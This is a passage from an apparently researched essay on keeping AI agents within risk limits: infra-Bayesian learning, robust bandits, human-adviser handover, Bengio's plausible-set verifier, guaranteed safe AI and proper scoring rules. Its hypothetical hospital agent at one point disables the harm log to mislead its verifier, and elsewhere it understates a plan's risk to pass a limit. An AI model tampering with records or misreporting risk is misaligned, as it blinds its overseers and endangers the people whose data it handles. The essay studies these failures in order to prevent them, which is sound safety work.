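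The weights may also be no better justified than the single probability the set was meant to replace. Raising the weight of the 3% theory from 19% to 21% would reverse the decision, and few people could justify choosing one weight over the other.

Using the upper probability has the opposite fault, because a plan can be ruled out by the least credible distribution in the set. Elga describes a compromise by Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), who give each distribution a degree of reliability and apply the maxmin rule only to those that are reliable enough. If reliability is measured by weight and the cut-off is 10%, plan B is still ruled out by the theory that puts its risk at 3%, but a theory with a weight of one in a million is ignored. The designer then has to choose the cut-off as well as the 1% risk threshold.

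## Can an agent learn while reasoning with sets of probabilities?

A credal set protects an agent only if it contains the true distribution, but a set wide enough to guarantee that may leave the agent unable to learn. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that addresses this by making each hypothesis a set of distributions. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy began publishing it in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa, starts from the point that an agent can't learn a full model of a world more complex than itself, but may be able to learn some of the world's properties.

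Their example is a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may come from a process the agent could never model. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for those bits too, and it is false if those probabilities are wrong. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every other bit is 0, so it is true whatever produces the rest. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) likewise presents the theory as a response to cases where the agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible.

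A partial hypothesis could have helped the hospital's agent. Its shared-power hypothesis gave the right risk of losing records but overestimated delays, so the agent abandoned it. A hypothesis that put the risk of loss at 3% and made no prediction about delays would have been true, so no number of punctual migrations could have been evidence against it.

An agent with such a hypothesis assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open. If it has several hypotheses, it can give them weights and value a plan at

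the sum, over all hypotheses, of weight × lowest expected utility of the plan under that hypothesis.

It therefore assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages between them. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

### An update that remembers the rest of the plan

An agent that follows the maxmin rule can make a plan and later drop it for no good reason. Making its set of probability distributions rectangular prevents this, but sometimes requires adding distributions that contradict what the agent knows. Infra-Bayesianism instead changes how the agent updates.

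Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them:

- In Copy, it earns 1 if it names the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

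If the agent can't randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" every time. That earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Always naming the right side would earn 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. This had a 50% chance in both environments, so the agent learns nothing about which one it is in by applying Bayes' rule to each. Either answer might earn 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

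The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by representing each environment as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a number called the offset. The value of a reward f is λ × (its expectation under μ) + b. When the agent observes something, it updates each pair in three steps:

1. It removes the histories that the observation rules out, without scaling the others back up to 100%.
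2. It adds to the offset the expected reward that its plan would have earned in the removed histories.
3. It shifts and rescales all the values together, so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1.

After heads, half the probability remains in each environment. The plan would have earned 1 after tails in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse Heads, so the offsets are half those values, 0.5 and 0.25. The table shows the values before rescaling, which doesn't change their order.

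| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. These figures are the same ones it would have computed for the two complete plans before the coin landed, so its later choice can't conflict with its earlier one.

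Applying this update to a risk limit has the same effect as judging the whole policy by the agent's initial beliefs. The hospital's agent could look at the ambiguous lamp and still carry out plan B, but it could also wipe the disks after finding the power unit faulty.

### The meteor objection

In the forum discussion of the introduction, a commenter imagined an agent choosing between gambling machines while a meteor might crash through the ceiling. The commenter wanted the agent to ignore the meteor and gamble sensibly, but an agent that assumes the worst would assume that the meteor hits. The reply was that the agent could give 95% weight to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. The worst case under the second hypothesis is death whatever the agent does, so that hypothesis lowers the value of every action equally and doesn't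 affect the choice.

The commenter answered that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value even if the meteor hits. This was conceded in the reply for an agent with no probabilities for the meteor. An agent with weights says goodbye only if it gives up little by doing so. Suppose the meteor hitting has a weight of 5%, and a goodbye is worth 1 if it hits but loses the agent 0.1 in winnings otherwise. The expected gain from saying goodbye is 0.05 and the expected loss is 0.095, so the agent keeps gambling.

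This reply works for an agent that compares plans with each other, but a risk limit requires comparing each plan with a fixed threshold. If a hypothesis with a weight of 5% allows harm to be certain whatever the agent does, every plan has a risk of at least 5%, and a 1% limit forbids them all. The designer could subtract the risk of doing nothing, computed in the same way, but then the agent would again let failing servers fail.

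Another commenter, who liked the theory, objected that it still relies on physically impossible operations, such as calculations over all possible hypotheses. Later work partly answers this objection by studying smaller classes of hypotheses.

### A game against a limited adversary

Much of that work concerns bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In a robust bandit, an adversary first picks the true hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows. This hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. Each round then goes as follows:

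1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from that arm's true credal set.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives the corresponding reward.

The learner's regret after T rounds is

R = T × V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the highest reward per round that someone who knew h* could guarantee. The learner isn't compared with someone who also knew what the adversary would do.

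In the thesis on imprecise bandits, Kosoy describes a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips and leaves the division open. The program can learn that average and choose the light settings that work best under the worst possible division.

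Kosoy proved that for a class of hypotheses like this one, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T. If it were exactly √T, the learner would fall short by a total of 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so its average shortfall per round would drop from 0.01 to 0.001. The hypotheses in this class are linear equations about average outcomes. Kosoy reports that inequalities about the average reward often gave poor results, which matters here because "this plan's risk is at most 1%" is an inequality.

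*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to many other problems. For the linear class, it made the regret proportional to the number of unknown parameters instead of the square of that number. For tasks in which an agent passes through several states and then starts again, it improved the best known regret from T^(2/3) to √T. The work on these tasks did use inequalities, but with a finite number of states and actions.

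Appel and Kosoy's learner forecasts outcomes through an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. Forecasts of reward can still be too high. If a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 and the real average is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 doesn't contradict the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who makes money whenever forecasts of reward are too high. The market sets its forecasts to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely.

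For rewards between 0 and 1, this limits the total overestimate over T rounds to about 4.1√T, with 95% confidence. If the reward is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for harm, the learner may underestimate risk by an average of up to 4.1 percentage points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.4 points over a million. Lowering this bound to 0.1 points takes about 17 million rounds.

### What a computer can solve quickly

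Appel and Kosoy did not try to make their method computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case with √T regret in which computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds. The arms and the outcomes must each fill a ball, the reward must be linear, and the hypotheses must again be linear equations about average outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker T^(2/3) bound, and GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T from their notes. Ignoring constants, this lowers the regret bound over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

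The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen so far. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less. It plays the arm with the best score until the average outcome lies clearly outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include that outcome. Each enlargement is so large that only about log T of them occur.

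Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list) or letting the arms fill a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. A designer therefore can't assume that a realistic set of partial hypotheses will lead to a usable program.

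### Pessimistic about outcomes, optimistic about hypotheses

These learners achieve low regret partly by being optimistic. Kosoy's algorithm acts on the hypothesis that guarantees the highest reward among those the data have not ruled out. The learner does well if that hypothesis is right, and if not, the outcomes will reveal the error and the learner can discard the hypothesis.

Suppose the hospital's agent has two hypotheses about plan B's risk of losing records: it is between 0 and 0.5%, or it is between 2% and 3%. Plan B is worth 15 without a loss, a loss subtracts 400, and plan A is worth 8 after allowing for losses. Plan B's expected value is at least 13 under the first hypothesis and at least 3 under the second, so an optimistic agent acts on the first and tries plan B. If the true risk is 3%, the agent will lose records about three times in 100 migrations. Three or more losses would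 have at most a 1.4% chance under the first hypothesis, so the agent would have good grounds to drop that hypothesis. But if the agent had been checking its 1% limit against the hypothesis it was acting on, plan B would have passed every check until then.

A regret bound permits this because it limits total losses, not the chance of any particular loss. Suppose the reward in each round is 0 if harm occurs and 1 otherwise, and some arm never causes harm. Regret is then the expected number of harms. If regret after T rounds is √T, the share of rounds that end in harm falls to 1% after 10,000 rounds, but by then the learner has caused 100 harms on average, and the number keeps rising. Making the loss from each harm a thousand times larger doesn't change this, because the regret bound grows by the same factor.

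The bandit results don't cover irreversible harm, because in a bandit problem the learner can choose from the same arms every round, whatever happened before. A hospital that loses its only copy of a patient's records no longer has the same options afterwards.

### Tests on small problems

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for small problems in which the state never changes. When its set contained only one probability distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. It also faced a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent correctly left the dollar whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, but it knew all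 the rules in advance and had nothing to learn.

In another test, one arm had a 30% to 70% chance of paying off and the other had a 40% to 80% chance. These probabilities could change in any way from round to round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed at least a 40% chance, and would have done so even if the first arm had paid more for a long time. Soares's complaint about maxmin agents that never learn from good luck applies here. Appel and Kosoy's theory partly answers it by allowing several hypotheses to be true at once. If the first arm always has at least a 60% chance of paying off, and a low-regret agent has this as one of its hypotheses, the agent will eventually earn about that much or more.

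The test that most resembled a risk limit had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%. The agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was the 70% one, but none to whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

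| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the dangerous arm. If so, the misinformed Bayesian agent typically kept pulling that arm until the catastrophe happened. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically made it choose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

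Even the cautious agent had a catastrophe in 4% of the runs in the mostly risky setting, four times what a 1% limit on the whole run would allow. It assumed that the arm with the higher reward was dangerous, but it had to try the arms to find out which one that was.

### Traps and a human adviser

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the agent acts afterwards. Suppose that in one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 every round, while taking action b even once means a reward of 0 forever after. In a second environment, the actions have the opposite effects. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so no algorithm can have low regret in both.

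Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid this difficulty by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again, or by ignoring the lasting harm from earlier mistakes. Kosoy points out that sufficiently general algorithms whose guarantees ignore this harm eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

Kosoy's proposal is to let the agent hand over a decision to a human adviser and watch what the adviser does. The agent works as follows:

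1. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans by it for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the adviser might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, it lets the adviser act, then updates its beliefs from the adviser's choice and the result.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

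The check in step 2 is pessimistic between hypotheses, because a single remaining hypothesis can stop the agent from acting alone. Suppose the hospital's agent thinks plan B is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It expects the administrators to use plan B 10% of the time if it is safe and never if it is dangerous. Whenever the agent would like to try plan B, it leaves the decision to them. If they avoid plan B 44 times in a row, the probability that it is safe falls below 1%, and with η at 1% the agent gives up on plan B without having wiped a disk.

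Kosoy proved that, for an agent that plans about n rounds ahead, regret grows no faster than n^(3/4) and the number of handovers no faster than about n^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent that plans 10,000 rounds ahead would ask for help at most about ten times. But the constants can be large, and they grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

The proof requires one of a finite number of full models to be true, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose models all leave out the shared power supply. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis by mistake. A lower η makes that less likely, but in Kosoy's bound the number of handovers grows in proportion to 1/η.

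The adviser must also never make an irreversible mistake, and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every situation. These conditions are plausible when administrators can leave the records where they are while they think. They are much less plausible when the old servers are already failing, because an adviser who hesitates may then lose records permanently.

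## Can the most pessimistic plausible theory serve as the check?

Kosoy's agent hands over a decision if even one of its remaining hypotheses gives it reason to. A verifier can apply a risk limit similarly, rejecting a plan if its risk exceeds the limit under any theory that still fits the evidence. Bengio described this idea in February 2024 in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. If the correct theory is among those that still fit, any plan that passes this check is within the risk limit.

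The difficulty is deciding which theories fit well enough to count. Later that year, Bengio and colleagues calculated how unlikely a theory must become before a verifier can safely ignore it. In their work, a theory is a complete hypothesis about the world that assigns every plan a probability of harm. Its weight is the probability that it is true, which starts at a prior and is updated with new data by Bayes' rule.

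### When the data are independent

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For each theory, the verifier multiplies the theory's weight by the plan's risk under it. The verifier then picks the theory with the highest product and uses the plan's risk under that theory. With enough data, this risk is at least as high as the true risk.

The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory t has a larger weight than any other. If c is the theory that the verifier picks, then

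weight(t) × risk(c) ≥ weight(c) × risk(c) ≥ weight(t) × risk(t).

The left inequality holds because t has the largest weight, and the right one because c has the highest product. Dividing by weight(t) gives risk(c) ≥ risk(t).

Nobody knows when there is enough data, and until then this rule can be less cautious than a plain average. Suppose plan B has a 3% risk under the true theory and a 0.8% risk under the only other theory. If the true theory has a weight of 15%, the average risk is 1.13%, which is over the 1% limit. But weight times risk is 0.45% for the true theory and 0.68% for the false one, so the rule picks the false theory and approves the plan, since 0.8% is under the limit. The rule would pick the true theory only if that theory's weight were above 21%.

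An agent's data aren't independent anyway, because what it has learned so far affects what it does next.

### How far the truth can fall

Without independence, the true theory may never have the most weight. It can also lose weight by chance, when something happens that is unlikely under that theory. Bengio and colleagues bound this loss using the fact that the inverse of the true theory's weight never rises on average.

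Suppose the true theory says a coin is fair, a false theory gives heads a 90% chance, and each theory has a weight of 50%. The inverse of the true theory's weight is 2. Heads would lower that weight to 36%, making the inverse 2.8. Tails would raise it to 83%, making the inverse 1.2. Since the coin is fair, both outcomes are equally likely, and the expected inverse after the toss is 2, the same as before.

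This inverse weight behaves like the price of a share that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could make a profit on average by buying the share and selling it as soon as that happened. Since no such profit is possible, the true theory's weight has at least a 99% chance of never falling below a hundredth of its prior value. In general, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior value during the agent's whole lifetime, however the agent chooses its actions.

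### The plausible set

The verifier now ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. With α at 1, only the top theory remains. A smaller α lets in more theories, and any theory with a weight of at least α stays.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory therefore stays in this plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, a plan's true risk cannot exceed the highest risk that any theory in the set assigns to it. This removes the optimizer's curse, as a Wasserstein ball does when it contains the true distribution.

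The condition requires a very small α. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001 and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100,000. A theory can then block a plan even if the verifier is 99.99% sure that the theory is false.

Ruling out such a theory can take a long time. Suppose plan A's risk is 0.5% under the true theory and 2% under a false one, and both start with equal weight. Pushing the false theory's weight below 10% takes about 270 migrations on average, but pushing it below one in 100,000 takes roughly 1,400. The verifier forbids plan A in the meantime, so the data must come from elsewhere, such as other hospitals or trials with dummy records. If a false theory differs from the true one only about a plan that nobody ever tries, no amount of data can distinguish them, and the false theory may block that plan forever.

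Realistic prior weights may be far smaller than 0.001. Bengio suggests giving simpler theories more weight, for example in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is the theory's length in bits. A theory 100 bits long, about twelve characters of ordinary text, would have a weight of around 10^(−30), and α would have to be around 10^(−32). Because nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, nobody can confirm that a given α is small enough.

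The true theory may be missing from the set with probability up to δ, and in that case an approved plan could be arbitrarily dangerous. With a 1% limit and δ at 1%, an approved plan could therefore have almost a 2% chance of doing harm.

### If the truth has no weight

If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise that weight, so no α is small enough to include the theory in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the verifier never settles on either of two wrong theories. A coin is fair, but the only theories give heads a 60% or a 40% chance. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for one side is typical, which makes the odds about 4 × 10^17 to 1. If the tossing continues, the odds will at some point favor the other theory just as strongly,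 and they will keep switching forever. With α at one in 100,000, a lead of 29 is enough to remove one of the theories from the plausible set, so if a plan is dangerous under only one of them, the verdict depends on when the plan is checked.

The verifier can also omit a theory because it only approximates the weights, for example with a neural network. Bengio considers this the most serious kind of error. Including a false theory mostly makes the verifier too cautious, but omitting a plausible one can make it confidently wrong. Sampling theories from the network won't reveal the gap, because the network almost never produces the missing theory. He proposes searching with a second, more exploratory generator, and making sure that the network covers every theory in the human literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have missed too.

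### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their checks on a simulated game with ten options, across 10,000 episodes. Each option has ten features that are on or off, and a hidden pattern determines which features add to the reward. The agent starts with equal prior weight on each of the 1,024 possible patterns, or about 0.001 each. The rewards also vary randomly. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. Episodes also end after 25 steps or if the check rejects every option.

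| Check | Risk that it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The real risk, which no actual verifier would know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average | The weighted average over all theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
| Highest product | The risk under the theory with the highest weight × risk | Very cautious, like the plausible set with a small α |
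| Plausible set, α near 0 | The highest risk in a large set | Few explosions but little reward, even at higher thresholds |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | The highest risk among very few theories | Frequent explosions, with more reward up to a point |

Even an agent with perfect knowledge can cause explosions at a threshold of 10%, because the threshold applies to each step. Over 25 steps with a 10% risk each, the chance of an explosion is 93%. Raising α too far also reduced the reward at this threshold, because many episodes ended early.

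With α in the middle of its range, the plausible set did about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. So the experiment shows that α controls caution, but not that a maximum is better than an average. The test also favored averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden patterns with the same probabilities that the agent assumed, and the main reason to use a maximum is that the agent's assumed probabilities may be wrong.

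The researchers also let an agent choose options at random, without a check or explosions, and compared the highest risk in the plausible set with the true risk. In this game the theory guarantees 99% reliability only if α is below about one in 102,000, and it guarantees nothing once α reaches one in 1,024. In practice, this estimate was much more reliable than the theory guarantees at larger values of α, and it often overestimated the risk. But when an option's true risk was 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate, so the good overall record came from the less dangerous options. A verifier with a large α could therefore look reliable in tests on ordinary plans and still approve the most dangerous plans.

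### Recorded harm and actual harm

A verifier learns about harm from records, and records can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that agree about everything except the meaning of "harm". Under one, it means that harm has occurred, and under the other, it means that the system has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights don't change.

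If the recording fails, the data start to favor the wrong theory. Suppose the hospital's agent disables the log that reports lost records and then uses plan B. The actual-harm theory predicts a report in 3% of migrations, while the recorded-harm theory, which takes the disabled log into account, predicts none. Each migration without a report lowers the odds of the actual-harm theory by 3%. If the two theories started with equal weights and α were one in 100,000, the actual-harm theory would drop out of the plausible set after about 380 migrations.

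The plausible set can still help before this happens. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to be in the set until the recording first fails. If the actual-harm theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the verifier would reject a plan to disable the log. This protects only against the first act of tampering, and only if the verifier can foresee that the plan involves tampering.

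### An agent that respects precedent

To make the check less overcautious, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed such an agent. It works as follows:

1. The agent ranks its world models by weight and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
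2. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.
3. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or if the agent's own worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor act.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

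Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as wiping an unchecked disk. For any such event, the agent's world models include one that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before the event, so the pessimistic model loses no weight relative to the true one. While the agent considers this model, any policy that would cause the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The protection therefore comes from a theory that no data can refute, which is also what made the verifier overcautious.

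The chance that the agent ever causes the event before it has happened under the mentor is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world model and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of it. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, keeping this chance below 1% requires β to be at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that w can be much larger in practice if the agent first watches the mentor for a long time and treats what it has learned as its new starting belief.

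The designers don't have to define the harmful event, or even think of it, as long as a program within set limits on time and memory could recognise it. But the agent is equally reluctant to cause good events that have never happened, such as the first use of a better treatment. The result also requires the true world model to be among the agent's models. Kosoy's proof allows only finitely many models, whereas Cohen and Hutter allow infinitely many. In exchange, they can't say how many times the agent will ask for help, and in general nobody could compute its decisions.

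### From the maximum back to an average

Later versions of Bengio's proposal use a single estimate of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would block another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. If a scenario has effectively zero probability, probabilities conditional on it are undefined, so the Scientist AI can also reject questions that assume it.

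In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design in more detail for LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. They would train a predictor to approximate the Bayesian average over explanations of its data. A guardrail would use the predictor to compare the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent. It would withhold the answer if releasing it raised the odds by more than a set factor. With a factor of two, the guardrail would block a rise in risk from one in a million to three in a million but allow a rise from 20% to 30%.

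The background risk then determines whether an unlikely theory can block an answer. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.1% predicts that releasing the answer will certainly do harm, and all the others predict that it makes no difference. Releasing the answer raises the average risk by about 0.1 percentage points. If the background risk is one in a million, that is a thousandfold increase, and the guardrail would block the answer. If the background risk is 1%, it is an increase of only a tenth, and the guardrail would release the answer.

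Bengio, Richardson and colleagues guarantee safety only relative to the ideal Bayesian beliefs that the predictor approximates. Their theorem doesn't establish whether those beliefs reflect the real hazards. They also note that many answers can each pass the guardrail and still add up to a large risk, so a designer must check or assume that the total is acceptable.

Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to let serious harm through. That chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar overall error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that this product is small, but nobody can compute either number directly. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that does severe harm only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each error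 independently had a 1% chance, all 10,000 would occur with a probability of 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers call the 1% illustrative. A single misconception could cause all these errors together.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities instead. When people act on forecasts, several different forecasts can each prove correct. For example, a startup's chance of success might be 10% if investors read a forecast of 10%, and 90% if they read a forecast of 90%. Heitzig accepts this influence, since people consult forecasts in order to act on them, but he worries that a predictor could learn to steer events by choosing between such answers. He therefore proposes a fixed rule that determines which set it reports. He adds that a guardrail could then test the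 upper probability of harm and approve, reject or defer. For example, if plan B's risk ranged from 0.8% to 3%, the guardrail could refer the decision to a person.

### A world model outside the agent

Another way to avoid relying on the agent's beliefs is to check its plans against a world model that someone else built. Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Each approach combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the agent meets the specification according to the model. The agent can remain a black box.

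They want the world model to cover both Bayesian uncertainty, represented by a distribution over models, and Knightian uncertainty. For human behavior, they suggest listing possible behaviors without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every behavior on the list. The hospital's model could assign a probability to disk failures but leave open whether a technician cuts the power during the migration. Plan A would still be safe, because the old disks keep the records until the agent has checked the copies. Plan B could lose the records, so the verifier would reject it regardless of how often technicians make this mistake.

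Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks low, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that provably follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers can build adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but an AI system that deals with the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem would probably need a model produced by machine learning. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

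The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This helps with known gaps, but a model that omits the shared power supply may also omit any uncertainty about it.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is a good reply for deliberate harm, where the AI has to predict the result to bring it about. It is weaker for accidents, since the hospital's agent can destroy records without being able to predict it.

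Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. This is true, but some approaches need fewer assumptions than others. Keeping a spare copy of the records in another building protects them against many kinds of failure that nobody has modelled.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, has funded this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

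The second thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Neither reason is that adequate world models proved impossible to build. The tools are still meant to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and to express limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

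The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where the modelling problem is often easier. To verify software, the world model may need to include little more than the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. A server migration also depends on hardware, and a proof that the copying software is correct wouldn't show that the disks share a power supply. Ammann also wants tools that monitor whether incoming observations fit the model. At the hospital, such a tool could detect that disks were failing together, though possibly only after some records were lost.

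## How can an agent be kept from profiting by optimistic beliefs?

Safeguarded AI and similar programmes would check an agent's plans against a world model that other people built. For many jobs nobody has such a model, so the agent has to estimate the risk itself, and its designers have to make sure it gains nothing by underestimating. They can reward it for accuracy, keep reward from influencing its risk model, fix the terms before it knows which plans the limit will block, or try to find out what it believes.

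### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule rates a forecast by what then happens. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting exactly the probability it believes, and a worse one with any other report. The best-known example is the Brier score, written here as a penalty:

(q − x)²,

where q is the reported probability of harm, and x is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent believes that the probability is p, its expected penalty is

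p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report doesn't affect the term p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting honestly. The score removes the motive to misreport as long as the agent has nothing else to gain from misreporting.

When the risk limit is binding, the agent can gain by understating the risk. Suppose the hospital scores the forecast for plan B whichever plan goes ahead, for example by running plan B on dummy records. If the agent believes the risk is 3% but reports 1%, its expected penalty rises by 0.02², or 0.0004, and it earns 5 more because it may take plan B. Reporting 3% is the better choice for the agent only if the hospital multiplies the Brier score by more than 12,500.

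The Brier score is weak here because it treats an error of two percentage points the same at every probability, as MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, punishes errors more heavily near 0 and 1. Under this score, shading from 3% to 1% costs

0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.013,

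so a weight of about 380 is enough. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers it for rare events such as a drought in Britain. But its incentive also fades as the harm gets rarer.

| Belief and report | Brier weight needed to offset a gain of 5 | Logarithmic weight needed |
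|---|---|---|
| 3%, reported as 1% | 12,500 | 380 |
| 3 in 10,000, reported as 1 in 10,000 | 125 million | 39,000 |
| 3 in a million, reported as 1 in a million | 1.25 trillion | 3.9 million |

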